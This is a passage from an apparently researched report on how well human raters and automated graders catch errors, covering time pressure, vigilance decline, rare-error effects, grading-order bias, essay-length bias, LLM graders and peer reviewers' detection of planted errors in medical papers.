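Suppose a chatbot's answer contains 12 factual claims, one of them false, and a rater can check one claim a minute. In four minutes, the rater has a one-in-three chance of reaching the false claim, assuming nothing makes it stand out. In two minutes, the chance halves to one in six, because it is proportional to the number of claims checked. By contrast, in the earlier example of a quick decision, cutting the time by more than two thirds lowered accuracy only from 88% to 73%. The drift-diffusion model does not describe the claim-checking task, because checking the first four claims provides no evidence about the fifth.

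Real raters don't choose claims at random. They will do better than one in three if the false claim looks odd and they check it early, and worse if it looks more plausible than the true ones.

Combining several raters can also lower the chance of catching an error. Majority voting helped the search judges because most of them could recognise a relevant article. But if five raters each check four of the 12 claims at random, the chance that at least three find the false one is 21%, compared with 33% for a single rater. If the employer acts on any one rater's flag, the chance rises to 87%, but false alarms also increase. If all five start at the top of the answer and run out of time after the fourth claim, none of them will find an error in the last eight, whatever the voting rule.

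The results for search judges therefore don't justify short time limits for checking long answers. The time a rater needs depends on how many steps they have to check, so 45 seconds may or may not be enough for a maths solution. The same is true of the limits in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, which were three minutes for a long passage and ten minutes for a program.

### Time limits and AI output

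The best recent evidence on how time affects judgements of AI output comes from images. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked 50,444 people to tell AI-generated pictures from real photographs and varied the display time at random. Display time played a significant role in accuracy, as did the complexity of the scene and the type of flaw. The researchers chose AI images that did not look artificial at first glance, so people had to search for a flaw, such as a distorted hand or an impossible shadow. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), quick decisions were close to guesswork and slower ones were more accurate, but the 165 participants chose their own pace, so time may not have caused the difference.

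There is less evidence on written answers. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) had people judge whether a language model's answers of varying lengths were correct. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of reading time. The paper suggests that future studies use time limits to separate them.

Other experiments measured how much people rely on AI help when they are short of time. In a pathology task described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants gave AI advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. This modest increase covers reliance on all advice, not just wrong advice.

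Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents of varying trustworthiness and write a reasoned decision. People who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who started without one when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who had started without the chatbot, but did little for those who had used it from the start. Participants were writing rather than rating, but a rater also starts with a finished answer from a chatbot, and may likewise benefit less from extra time than someone who tries the question first.

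## Lapses of attention over long sessions

Even raters with enough time for each answer may miss more errors as a session goes on. Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War, when radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. The operators watched for small blips on their screens during long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on military monitoring work, they missed more blips the longer they watched.

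In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why attention lapses over long sessions. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he designed. For two hours, people watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have confirmed it. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

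A rater's task is somewhat different, because a wrong step in a chatbot's answer stays on the screen, while a double jump is over in a moment. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline for signals that stay in view. But a rater whose attention drifts while reading may pass over the wrong step and never go back to it.

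### Why detection falls

Some psychologists attribute these lapses to overload, arguing that constant monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. Others blame boredom. They think the task is so undemanding that people respond automatically or start thinking about something else. People may also notice as many signals as before but become more reluctant to report them. They may expect too many signals at first, then require stronger evidence before reporting one as they learn how rare signals are.

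Evidence supports both overload and boredom as explanations for declining attention. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance declined more when a task drew on both spatial and verbal memory than when it drew on only one, as overload theories predict. But when the psychologist Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, detection hardly declined, although people missed signals throughout. This small decline is hard to explain if demanding work drains attention. In later experiments, extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned.

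The evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion is more consistent. False alarms usually fall along with hits, as expected if people become more reluctant to report anything. In 1978 the psychologist Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tended to report too many signals at first, then cut back towards the true number. This adjustment seemed to explain much of the shift in criterion.

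It is harder to establish whether people also get worse at telling signals from non-signals. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. However, many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms, which can distort the sensitivity calculation. Suppose an observer detects 84% of signals in the first half hour and 69% in the second, with no false alarms in either. Because the false alarm rate cannot fall below zero, the whole drop in detections is counted as a loss of sensitivity. With the usual correction for rates of zero, d′, the measure of sensitivity, falls by about 0.5 even if the observer has only become more reluctant to report.

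Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to watch a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, names of other animals, which tempted them into false alarms. When the researchers compared only responses to targets and lures, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older research, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them on this point.

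A lapse of attention looks much like a stricter criterion, because someone who has stopped paying attention reports neither real signals nor false ones. Researchers can separate the two by varying how obvious the signals are, since an attentive observer with a strict criterion misses mostly faint signals, while one whose mind has wandered misses obvious ones too. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. Hemmerich and colleagues note that later studies with the same method have confirmed only the changes in criterion and lapses.

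An employer could use this method by planting a few blatant errors among the subtle ones. A rater who misses the blatant errors probably needs a break. If a rater catches those but misses more and more of the subtle ones, a reminder that errors are still coming may help more than a break.

### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

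*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, so at least part of the effect is a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Experience doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, who both look for very rare targets. In North American breast screening, for example, about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

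If raters behave like the baggage searchers, they will miss a larger share of a chatbot's errors as the chatbot improves. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 answers with the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. If half of the answers are faulty, the rater approves 35 of the 500 faulty ones. If the developer improves the chatbot until only 1% are faulty, the rater approves 3 of the 10. The improvement reduces the number of faulty answers fifty-fold but reduces the number of faulty answers approved only about twelve-fold.

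This rater still looks at every answer but gives up sooner and needs more evidence to object, whereas the rater in the cost-benefit example stopped checking the improved chatbot altogether. Both could happen at once.

The size of the effect may differ for text. In a baggage image, the main difficulty is finding the object, whereas a rater can look straight at a wrong step in an argument and still accept it. Miss rates for subtle errors could therefore be high even when errors are common. Asking raters to choose between two answers removes the influence of their threshold for reporting an error, but a rater who stops reading early can still choose the faulty answer.

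### Grading one assignment after another

Grading a long queue of assignments is closer to a chatbot rater's job. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied grading at a large American university that uses Canvas, an online system for submitting and marking coursework. Their main sample contained about 10 million grades given by people. After the researchers allowed for students' past grades and other differences, assignments that a grader marked 50th to 60th scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. That is a loss of 2 points if an assignment's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The graders' comments also became more negative, by 0.13 standard deviations, and less polite, by 0.08.

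Canvas lists students alphabetically by default. When graded in that order, students with surnames from U to Z scored about 0.6 points lower on a 100-point scale than those from A to E, according to KQED's report on a 2024 draft of the study. The strongest evidence that differences between the students don't explain this gap comes from graders who worked from Z to A. They gave lower scores to the students with early surnames.

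Lower scores do not necessarily mean worse grading, because graders might get better at spotting mistakes as they go along. Pei and colleagues therefore counted how often students asked for a regrade. Students whose work came late in the queue did so more often, even after allowing for their scores, though the increase was less than half a percentage point. But the researchers defined a submission's place in the queue by the last time its grade changed, so a submission regraded after a complaint could count as graded late. This would create some of the link between late grading and complaints. Students also have little reason to complain about mistakes in their work that the grader overlooked, so regrade requests provide almost no evidence of how often graders miss mistakes.

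Mackworth's observers became less willing to report a signal, while the graders seem to have become more willing to take off marks, so fatigue does not necessarily make raters lenient. An item's position in the sequence may not have a consistent effect. Pei and colleagues cite a 2022 crowdsourcing experiment by Wang and Pananjady in which the relation between position and ratings varied from item to item. Practice can also counteract fatigue. Maddalena's search judges, for example, tended to do worse on the first articles of a new topic.

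None of these studies followed people rating AI output through a session, so we can't tell from them how many more errors a chatbot rater misses in the third hour than in the first. To measure that, an experimenter could plant errors at random points, so that the same error came early for some raters and late for others. The experimenter would also need to include correct answers throughout the session, to tell whether the raters' ability to detect errors had changed or only their willingness to report them.

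### The parole judges

The best-known study of long decision sessions, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges in Israeli parole hearings. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two food breaks. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After each break, the rate jumped back to about 65%.

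Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to refuse the request and leave things as they are. Favourable rulings did take more work, lasting 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

This explanation assumes that the order of cases was arbitrary. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that it was not. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline remained as large.

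Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce a steep decline even with cases in random order. Judges have to finish a case before they take a break, so a judge with five minutes left might put off a case that looks long. In Glöckner's simulation, only 12% of favourable cases would fit into those five minutes, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases merit a favourable ruling, the favourable share of the cases that fit is

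(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

This can happen only if judges can guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew no details of upcoming cases, but Glöckner thinks surface cues, such as the amount of paperwork, could be enough. When he removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline disappeared. It came back when he made successive rulings slightly correlated and, as Danziger and colleagues had done, dropped the last 5% of cases.

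More recent data show a smaller decline. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting and found that parole rates fell from 60% to around 30% within a session. The presence of a lawyer did not explain the decline, and the researchers found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. However, two of the four researchers also worked on the original study. The 2011 paper also attributes the order of cases to when the lawyers arrived, whereas the 2025 paper cites officials who said that the prison service set it at random. The order probably affected rulings, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

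*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, avoids most of this dispute because an electronic system assigned the cases in effectively random order. It also links fatigue to poorer decisions about risk.

Parole rulings have no known correct answers, so a change in the parole rate does not show when the judges were right. If tired people prefer the easier decision, the effect on raters depends on which decision the task makes easier. For example, if raters must explain every error they report but not every approval, approving is less work.

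### Breaks and inserted errors

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call reduced or eliminated the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. The air force responded to his findings by drastically shortening radar shifts. An employer could provide similar rest by having two people take turns every half hour, but shorter pauses may be enough. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30 seconds off every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

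Rest does not change how rare errors are, and the low-prevalence effect has proved harder to remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it. Neither making people respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped them find rare targets. The only method that worked was to interrupt the ordinary searches with bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

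An employer could do something similar by inserting batches of answers with many planted errors and telling raters which errors they missed. Raters would probably catch more errors afterwards, but might also reject more sound answers. The planted errors should resemble the ones the employer most wants to catch, because Wolfe and colleagues found that adding common targets did not help people find the rare ones.

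Having each item checked twice is a simpler alternative to inserting test items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over double screening. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but a target's rarity still mattered more than its reward. Practice material may also help, since people who first practise with frequent signals detect more when signals become rare.

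Shuffling the order of the work can spread the effects of fatigue more fairly, though it does not reduce the fatigue itself. In May 2024, Canvas added an option to grade in random order after the company saw a draft of the grading study, according to The Hechinger Report. Random order keeps the same students from always being graded last. An AI developer can also shuffle answers so that tired raters do not judge one model's answers more often than another's. But if tired raters miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones, shuffling will not keep that pattern out of the training data.

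## Essay graders and the length of essays

Graders with little time need something they can judge at a glance, and an essay's length is easier to judge than its argument. The best-known dispute about this concerns the SAT, an American college admission test. The College Board, which runs the test, added a 25-minute essay in March 2005 and kept an essay, in changing forms, until 2021. Students read a short passage about an issue and argued for a point of view. Two trained readers each graded the essay from 1 to 6, and their grades added up to a score out of 12. If their grades differed by more than one point, an expert settled the score.

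Winerip (2005), in the New York Times column *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, reports that readers were told to read each essay once and spend two to three minutes on it. *In Praise of Folly*, by the test tutor Applerouth, puts the usual time at no more than 90 seconds.

Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted the words in every graded sample the College Board had made public: 15 in a booklet for high schools, 23 on its website and 16 in the set it used to train readers. Grades rose with length, from 1 for the shortest essays, at about 100 words, to 6 for the longest, at about 400. Perelman told Winerip that someone who graded by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. When Winerip held up an essay too far away to read, Perelman guessed its grade correctly from its shape.

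In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007) found a weaker link in a much larger sample of 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. Word count correlated with score at 0.62 and explained 39% of the variance. An extra 100 words was associated with about 1.3 more points out of 12. But short essays could also do well, and one of 220 words scored 11.

On these figures, a guess based on length would typically miss the combined score by about 1.4 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, the guess would fall within half a grade on the six-point scale only a little more than half the time. Perelman's samples probably exaggerated the pattern, because the College Board had chosen them as examples for students and readers. Its officials told Winerip that readers also rewarded good short essays and that the College Board should have published some. The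 selection may also have influenced the grading, because readers who learn from a set in which the good essays are all long may come to expect length.

Readers may also have responded to how long an essay looked. After adjusting for the number of words, Kobrin and colleagues found that essays that reached the second page averaged 7.2 points, compared with 6.5 for those that did not. Large handwriting can push an essay onto the second page without adding words. But students who write large may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that reaching the second page raised the scores.

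Perelman found factual errors in some of the highest-scoring essays too. One that received a 6 described the "firing of two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862". The bombardment happened in early 1861 and involved about 4,000 shot and shells. Readers may have noticed the error and still given the essay a 6, because the official guide told them not to penalise wrong facts. One of its examples was a claim that the American Revolution began in 1842. College Board officials defended the rule as a fair allowance for anxious students who could not remember a date.

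We therefore can't tell from the grades how many factual errors readers noticed. Under the cost-benefit rule for checking, readers had no reason to look for errors because finding one had no benefit. Someone who sees only the grade of 6 may still assume that the facts are right.

### A program that graded by counting

Forty years earlier, the psychologist Ellis Page had shown how well a computer could predict grades from countable features. He began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in 1964 and described the early results in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. Page used the word "trin", short for intrinsic, for a quality that human judges care about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" for a measurable approximation to it. One prox for apt word choice was the proportion of uncommon words, which the computer found by checking each word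 against a list of common ones.

In the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes, including the number of words, commas and spelling errors. Page then used multiple regression to combine them into a weighted sum:

predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₀x₃₀

Each x is one of the proxes and each b is that prox's weight. The regression sets the weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to the teachers' grades. Once Page had put all the proxes on a common scale, length in words had the largest weight, 0.32, just ahead of variation in word length, at 0.30. The correlation between the predictions and the teachers' judgements was 0.71.

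Page then tested weights from one set of 138 essays on another 138 by different students. Under the heading "Which one is the computer?", he printed the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer). The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out from the teachers'.

The computer could match the teachers partly because the teachers agreed so loosely. Suppose each teacher's grade combines an opinion that all teachers share with a personal component that varies just as much. Any two teachers then correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with the shared opinion at √0.5, or about 0.71. A program that correlates with the shared opinion at ρ will correlate with an individual teacher at 0.71ρ. When ρ is 0.71, the program agrees with a teacher as well as another teacher does, but it explains only half the variance in the shared opinion. The unexplained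 half could include everything that requires reading the essay, such as whether its argument makes sense.

None of the 30 proxes depends on whether a statement is true. If a student moves the start of the American Revolution from 1775 to 1842, every count stays the same. Page acknowledged that his programs also largely ignored word order. High agreement with human grades will not reveal these gaps if errors of fact or word order are rare, or if the graders overlook them too.

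The same counts also predicted ratings of creativity. In 1966, Page had eight English teachers rate each of 256 essays on five traits. The program's predictions correlated at 0.71 with the ratings of creativity and at 0.69 with those of mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation. Page saw this as an answer to critics who thought a computer would fail to recognise originality. But it could also mean that the teachers' impressions of creativity depended partly on long words and long essays.

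A reward model learns its own features instead of using a fixed list like Page's, but it can also predict human ratings well without checking the facts.

### Whether longer essays deserve higher grades

Longer essays often contain more and better material, so a correlation between length and score does not prove that graders are biased. Kobrin and colleagues argue that students need some space to develop a point of view, and SAT readers were supposed to reward that development. In a timed test, length may also reflect how easily a student writes.

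Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, first tried to separate length from ability statistically. They used 2,389 English essays by secondary school students in Germany and Switzerland, graded by professional raters. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. Some of that increase may reflect real writing skill that the proficiency measures missed, because those measures (school grades, reading, listening and students' confidence in their writing) did not test writing directly.

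An experiment could avoid this problem. Kobrin and colleagues had suggested writing essays that differed only in length, with the same topic and examples, and having readers grade them as usual. Fleckenstein and colleagues instead selected 45 existing essays that had each received the same grade from two professional raters. They chose equal numbers of short, medium and long essays at each of three grades. Eighty-four trainee teachers then rated nine essays each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

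| Professional grade | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees gave longer essays lower scores on average, mainly because they graded long, weak ones harshly. Whether this was a bias is hard to tell, because the experiment used the professionals' grades to define equal quality. Suppose professionals add half a point to long essays and take half a point off short ones. A long essay and a short one that both receive a 3 then deserve 2.5 and 3.5. A trainee who ignored length would correctly prefer the short one.

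Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude that rewarding length is partly a reasonable shortcut, because they think it implausible that untrained teachers are less biased than experts. That premise is an assumption, not a result of the experiment. They also cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores correlated slightly more with length than novices' did, so training may strengthen the habit. But if professionals gave a constant bonus for length, the gap between short and long essays would be about the same at every grade. It was 0.84 points at the lowest grade and only 0.19 at the other two. The trainees may have counted mistakes, as the researchers suggest, since a long, weak essay usually contains more of them. Such essays were also rare, with only 15 in the pool of 1,308, and may have been unusual in other ways.

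Fleckenstein and colleagues review two earlier studies in which teachers gave higher grades to longer texts. A study of primary school writing found that length correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.62 but with ratings of grammar and spelling at only 0.09. If length alone had impressed those raters, they would probably have given longer texts better marks for grammar as well. This suggests that longer texts earned some of their marks by having more content.

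The effect of spelling is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can add errors without changing what an essay means. In one experiment, trainee teachers who were told to grade only the content still gave lower grades to essays with errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation. In another, such errors lowered essays' marks on criteria that concerned only content. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one quality influences the judgement of an unrelated one. Handwriting has also affected teachers' grades. A rater with these habits may distrust a correct answer because it is badly spelled, and has no spelling mistakes to raise suspicion when a chatbot's answer is fluent but wrong.

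### What students did with the finding

Perelman told Winerip that he would advise SAT candidates to write as much as possible and include plenty of facts, even invented ones. He did not teach his own students to write that way. Winerip's column appeared on 4 May 2005, three days before the second sitting of the new test. Salon (2005) quotes a student in Oregon who heard about the finding on her way to the test: "So we all tried to write as much as possible."

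The advice to write longer essays persisted. In 2010, 14-year-old Milo Beckman got a higher essay score on his second attempt at the SAT, although he thought the second essay was longer but worse. He asked other students for their scores and the number of lines they had written. Longer essays almost always scored higher in the 115 samples he collected, according to UPI (2010). Test-preparation companies spread the same message. PrepScholar's *How does SAT essay length affect your score*, for example, charts scores against word counts.

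Perelman also coached an 18-year-old, who received 5 out of 6 for an essay full of historical errors and sloppy reasoning, according to WORLD's *Writes of passage*. One student's score cannot show how much the advice helped, and readers were told to reward many of the features that coaches taught. In the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT*, a journalist who trained as an SAT reader says that readers were to favour varied sentences and vocabulary and to overlook minor errors in grammar and spelling.

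Length is a better guide to quality when students write only as much as they have to say. If they pad their essays to earn marks, a grader who relies on length will overrate the padded ones. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, studied a form of padding called shell language, which consists of stock phrases that frame an argument but could fit almost any topic.

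Perelman tested an extreme form of padding with BABEL, a program that generates grammatical nonsense from a few keywords. He ran its essays through e-rater, an automated grader from the testing company ETS that uses length as one of its main proxies for quality. Because e-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, he lengthened his essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random. He submitted 19 pairs of essays to a practice version of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. They scored between 4 and 6 out of 6.

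BABEL fooled a program, but a person reading the essays would probably have noticed they made no sense. Its success shows that a grader can predict scores well for ordinary essays and still fail on essays written to exploit its proxies. Bridgeman (2012), a researcher at ETS, disputed the claim that a machine can never predict performance on a later human-graded essay test as well as a human can. He may be right, but that test of accuracy relies on people writing normally and on human graders who may miss the same flaws as the machine.

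### Language models as graders

Graders that use language models can score answers on their meaning, so they need not rely on word counts as older graders did. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, ran nearly the experiment that Kobrin and colleagues had wanted, but with an automated grader instead of people. Their grader uses language models to identify relevant features in an answer and a regression to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5. They added text to 545 short answers to questions about workplace and social situations, then had the grader score them again.

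Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding a sentence that restated the situation made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, at 3.12. By contrast, when other researchers duplicated the text for an older neural network grader, its scores rose by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Coaching could still raise scores from the new grader, since adding a stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgemental lifted the average to 3.28. Walsh and Ivan, who work for a testing company, designed this grader to ignore padding, and the answers averaged only 54 words, so other language models may behave differently on full essays.

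Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared human grades with those from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. In a collection of essays with a single overall grade, length correlated with human grades at 0.71 and with the model's at 0.47. They conclude that the model avoided the human tendency to confuse length with quality, but a model that copied human grades with random mistakes would also show a weaker correlation. Llama's agreement with the human grades was about 0.6 at best, and 0.71 × 0.6 is 0.43, close to the 0.47 they found. In a second collection, with separate grades for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, length correlated more strongly with the model's grades (0.33) than with the human ones (0.18).

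This objection doesn't apply to other evidence that models reward length less than people do, because that evidence concerns the direction of the models' errors. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Llama models tended to give higher grades than human raters did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower grades to longer essays with minor language errors. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested four very small models and found that most of them also became harsher, relative to human graders, as essays got longer.

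The small models were still not good graders. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement with human grades using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The best model scored 0.388, while a formula that used only the length of the essay scored 0.523. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.769. However, a grader could also score badly on this measure by ignoring length when human raters reward it.

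The pattern also depends on the task. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions, and an extra 100 characters was associated with about 1 more point from human graders but only 0.5 from ChatGPT. *MMReview* (2025) found the opposite tendency in reviews of research papers, where language models gave longer papers higher scores in a way that did not match human reviewers' judgements. Earlier research found a similar preference for length when large models judged chatbot answers.

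Models can also rely on other surface features. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B graded learners' grammar about a point lower than human raters did on a five-point scale, with both brief and detailed instructions. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model took 1.9 points out of 10 off essays for informal wording, and a Qwen model took off 1.2. They took off less for grammar errors, 0.6 and 0.3 points respectively. Style may be part of what an essay grader should judge, but the experiment also included maths and programming, where content matters more. In those subjects, the only change of wording with a statistically significant effect was non-native phrasing in maths, which Qwen penalised.

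A language model that marks down clumsy writing may give especially high scores to text from another language model. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 20 Estonian school-leaving essays and then grade them in separate sessions. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points. Students' essays had averaged 18.2 points from GPT-4.1 and 13.95 from human graders. The researchers did not have people grade the generated essays, so the high scores could reflect better writing, a preference for the model's own style, or both.

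## Expert reviewers of medical papers and exam questions

SAT readers graded essays in a couple of minutes and were told to ignore wrong facts. Scientific journals ask their reviewers for a more thorough check. Before publishing a paper, an editor usually sends it to a few researchers in the same field, who report its weaknesses and advise whether to accept it. These peer reviewers are experts, they set their own pace, and finding faults is a large part of their job. But when the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, planted errors in papers to test its reviewers, the reviewers missed most of the errors.

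### Planted errors in medical papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses, or about 25% of the total. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

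If every reviewer had the same 25% chance of finding each weakness, only about 10% would have found none. The actual figure suggests that some reviewers were much less thorough than others, or knew much less about research methods.

Godlee and colleagues tested whether two reforms would improve reviews. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study, and the average for the groups that included them was 1.9, so an artificial setting probably doesn't explain the low numbers.

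Reviewers who did not know who had written the paper had about half the other reviewers' odds of recommending rejection, although the estimate is imprecise. If 40% of the other reviewers recommended rejection, for example, half the odds would mean 25%. Both groups found about as many weaknesses, so hiding the names seems to have shifted the reviewers' criterion for rejection without changing what they noticed.

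Schroter and colleagues ran a larger test in 2008 with three reports of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they removed the authors' names, added nine major errors to each report and invited 607 reviewers to take part. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, adds that the reports also contained five minor errors and that 418 to 522 people reviewed each one. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

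Reviewers also differed widely in this test. On the report with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. It would have been 1.4 at most if everyone had been equally likely to find any given error.

These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, because the researchers could count only what reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who finds that a trial did not really assign patients at random may recommend rejection without listing the other problems. The averages also leave out false alarms. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* notes that reviewers sometimes ask for inappropriate changes, so a reviewer who finds more planted errors may simply be making more criticisms.

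The planted errors do not seem to have been unusually difficult. Reviewers identified only a fifth of the natural reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*. Such deficiencies are often omissions. A reviewer of a trial should ask, for instance, whether the staff could have known which treatment the next patient would get, and how many patients dropped out. If the paper leaves this information out, no sentence in it looks wrong, so the reviewer has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

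Editors usually consult more than one reviewer and can act on a problem that only one of them reports. If three reviewers each have a 25% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. On average, the three would find between four and five of Godlee's eight weaknesses. This is the best case, because it assumes that all the errors are equally easy to find. If each reviewer instead had a 50% chance of finding each error in one half of the set and no chance of finding those in the other half, each would still find 25% on average, but three together would find only 44%, and no number of reviewers could find more than 50%.

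### Training reviewers

In a survey by the charity Sense about Science, 68% of reviewers thought formal training would help. But *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, which cites the survey, reports that training and mentoring schemes have had little effect, and that reviewers' performance declines over the years. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* likewise reports that short courses either failed to raise the rated quality of reviews or raised it only briefly.

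Editors do give higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology, according to the same article. Perhaps recognising a flawed analysis takes knowledge built up over years, which a short course can't replace. A reviewer without that knowledge would probably gain little from an extra hour with the paper.

A checklist might help reviewers know where to look. Medical researchers have written reporting guidelines that list what a paper on a trial should contain, so a reviewer can check for one item at a time. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a trial in which an additional review based on such guidelines may have slightly improved the papers, though the result was inconclusive.

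### Five minutes per exam question

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models, asked their reviewers for a more limited check. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a training data company, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Each contributor submitted a question, an answer and a rationale explaining why the answer is correct. The submitted answers became the gold labels, so if a reviewer misses a wrong one, every model that answers the question correctly loses a point.

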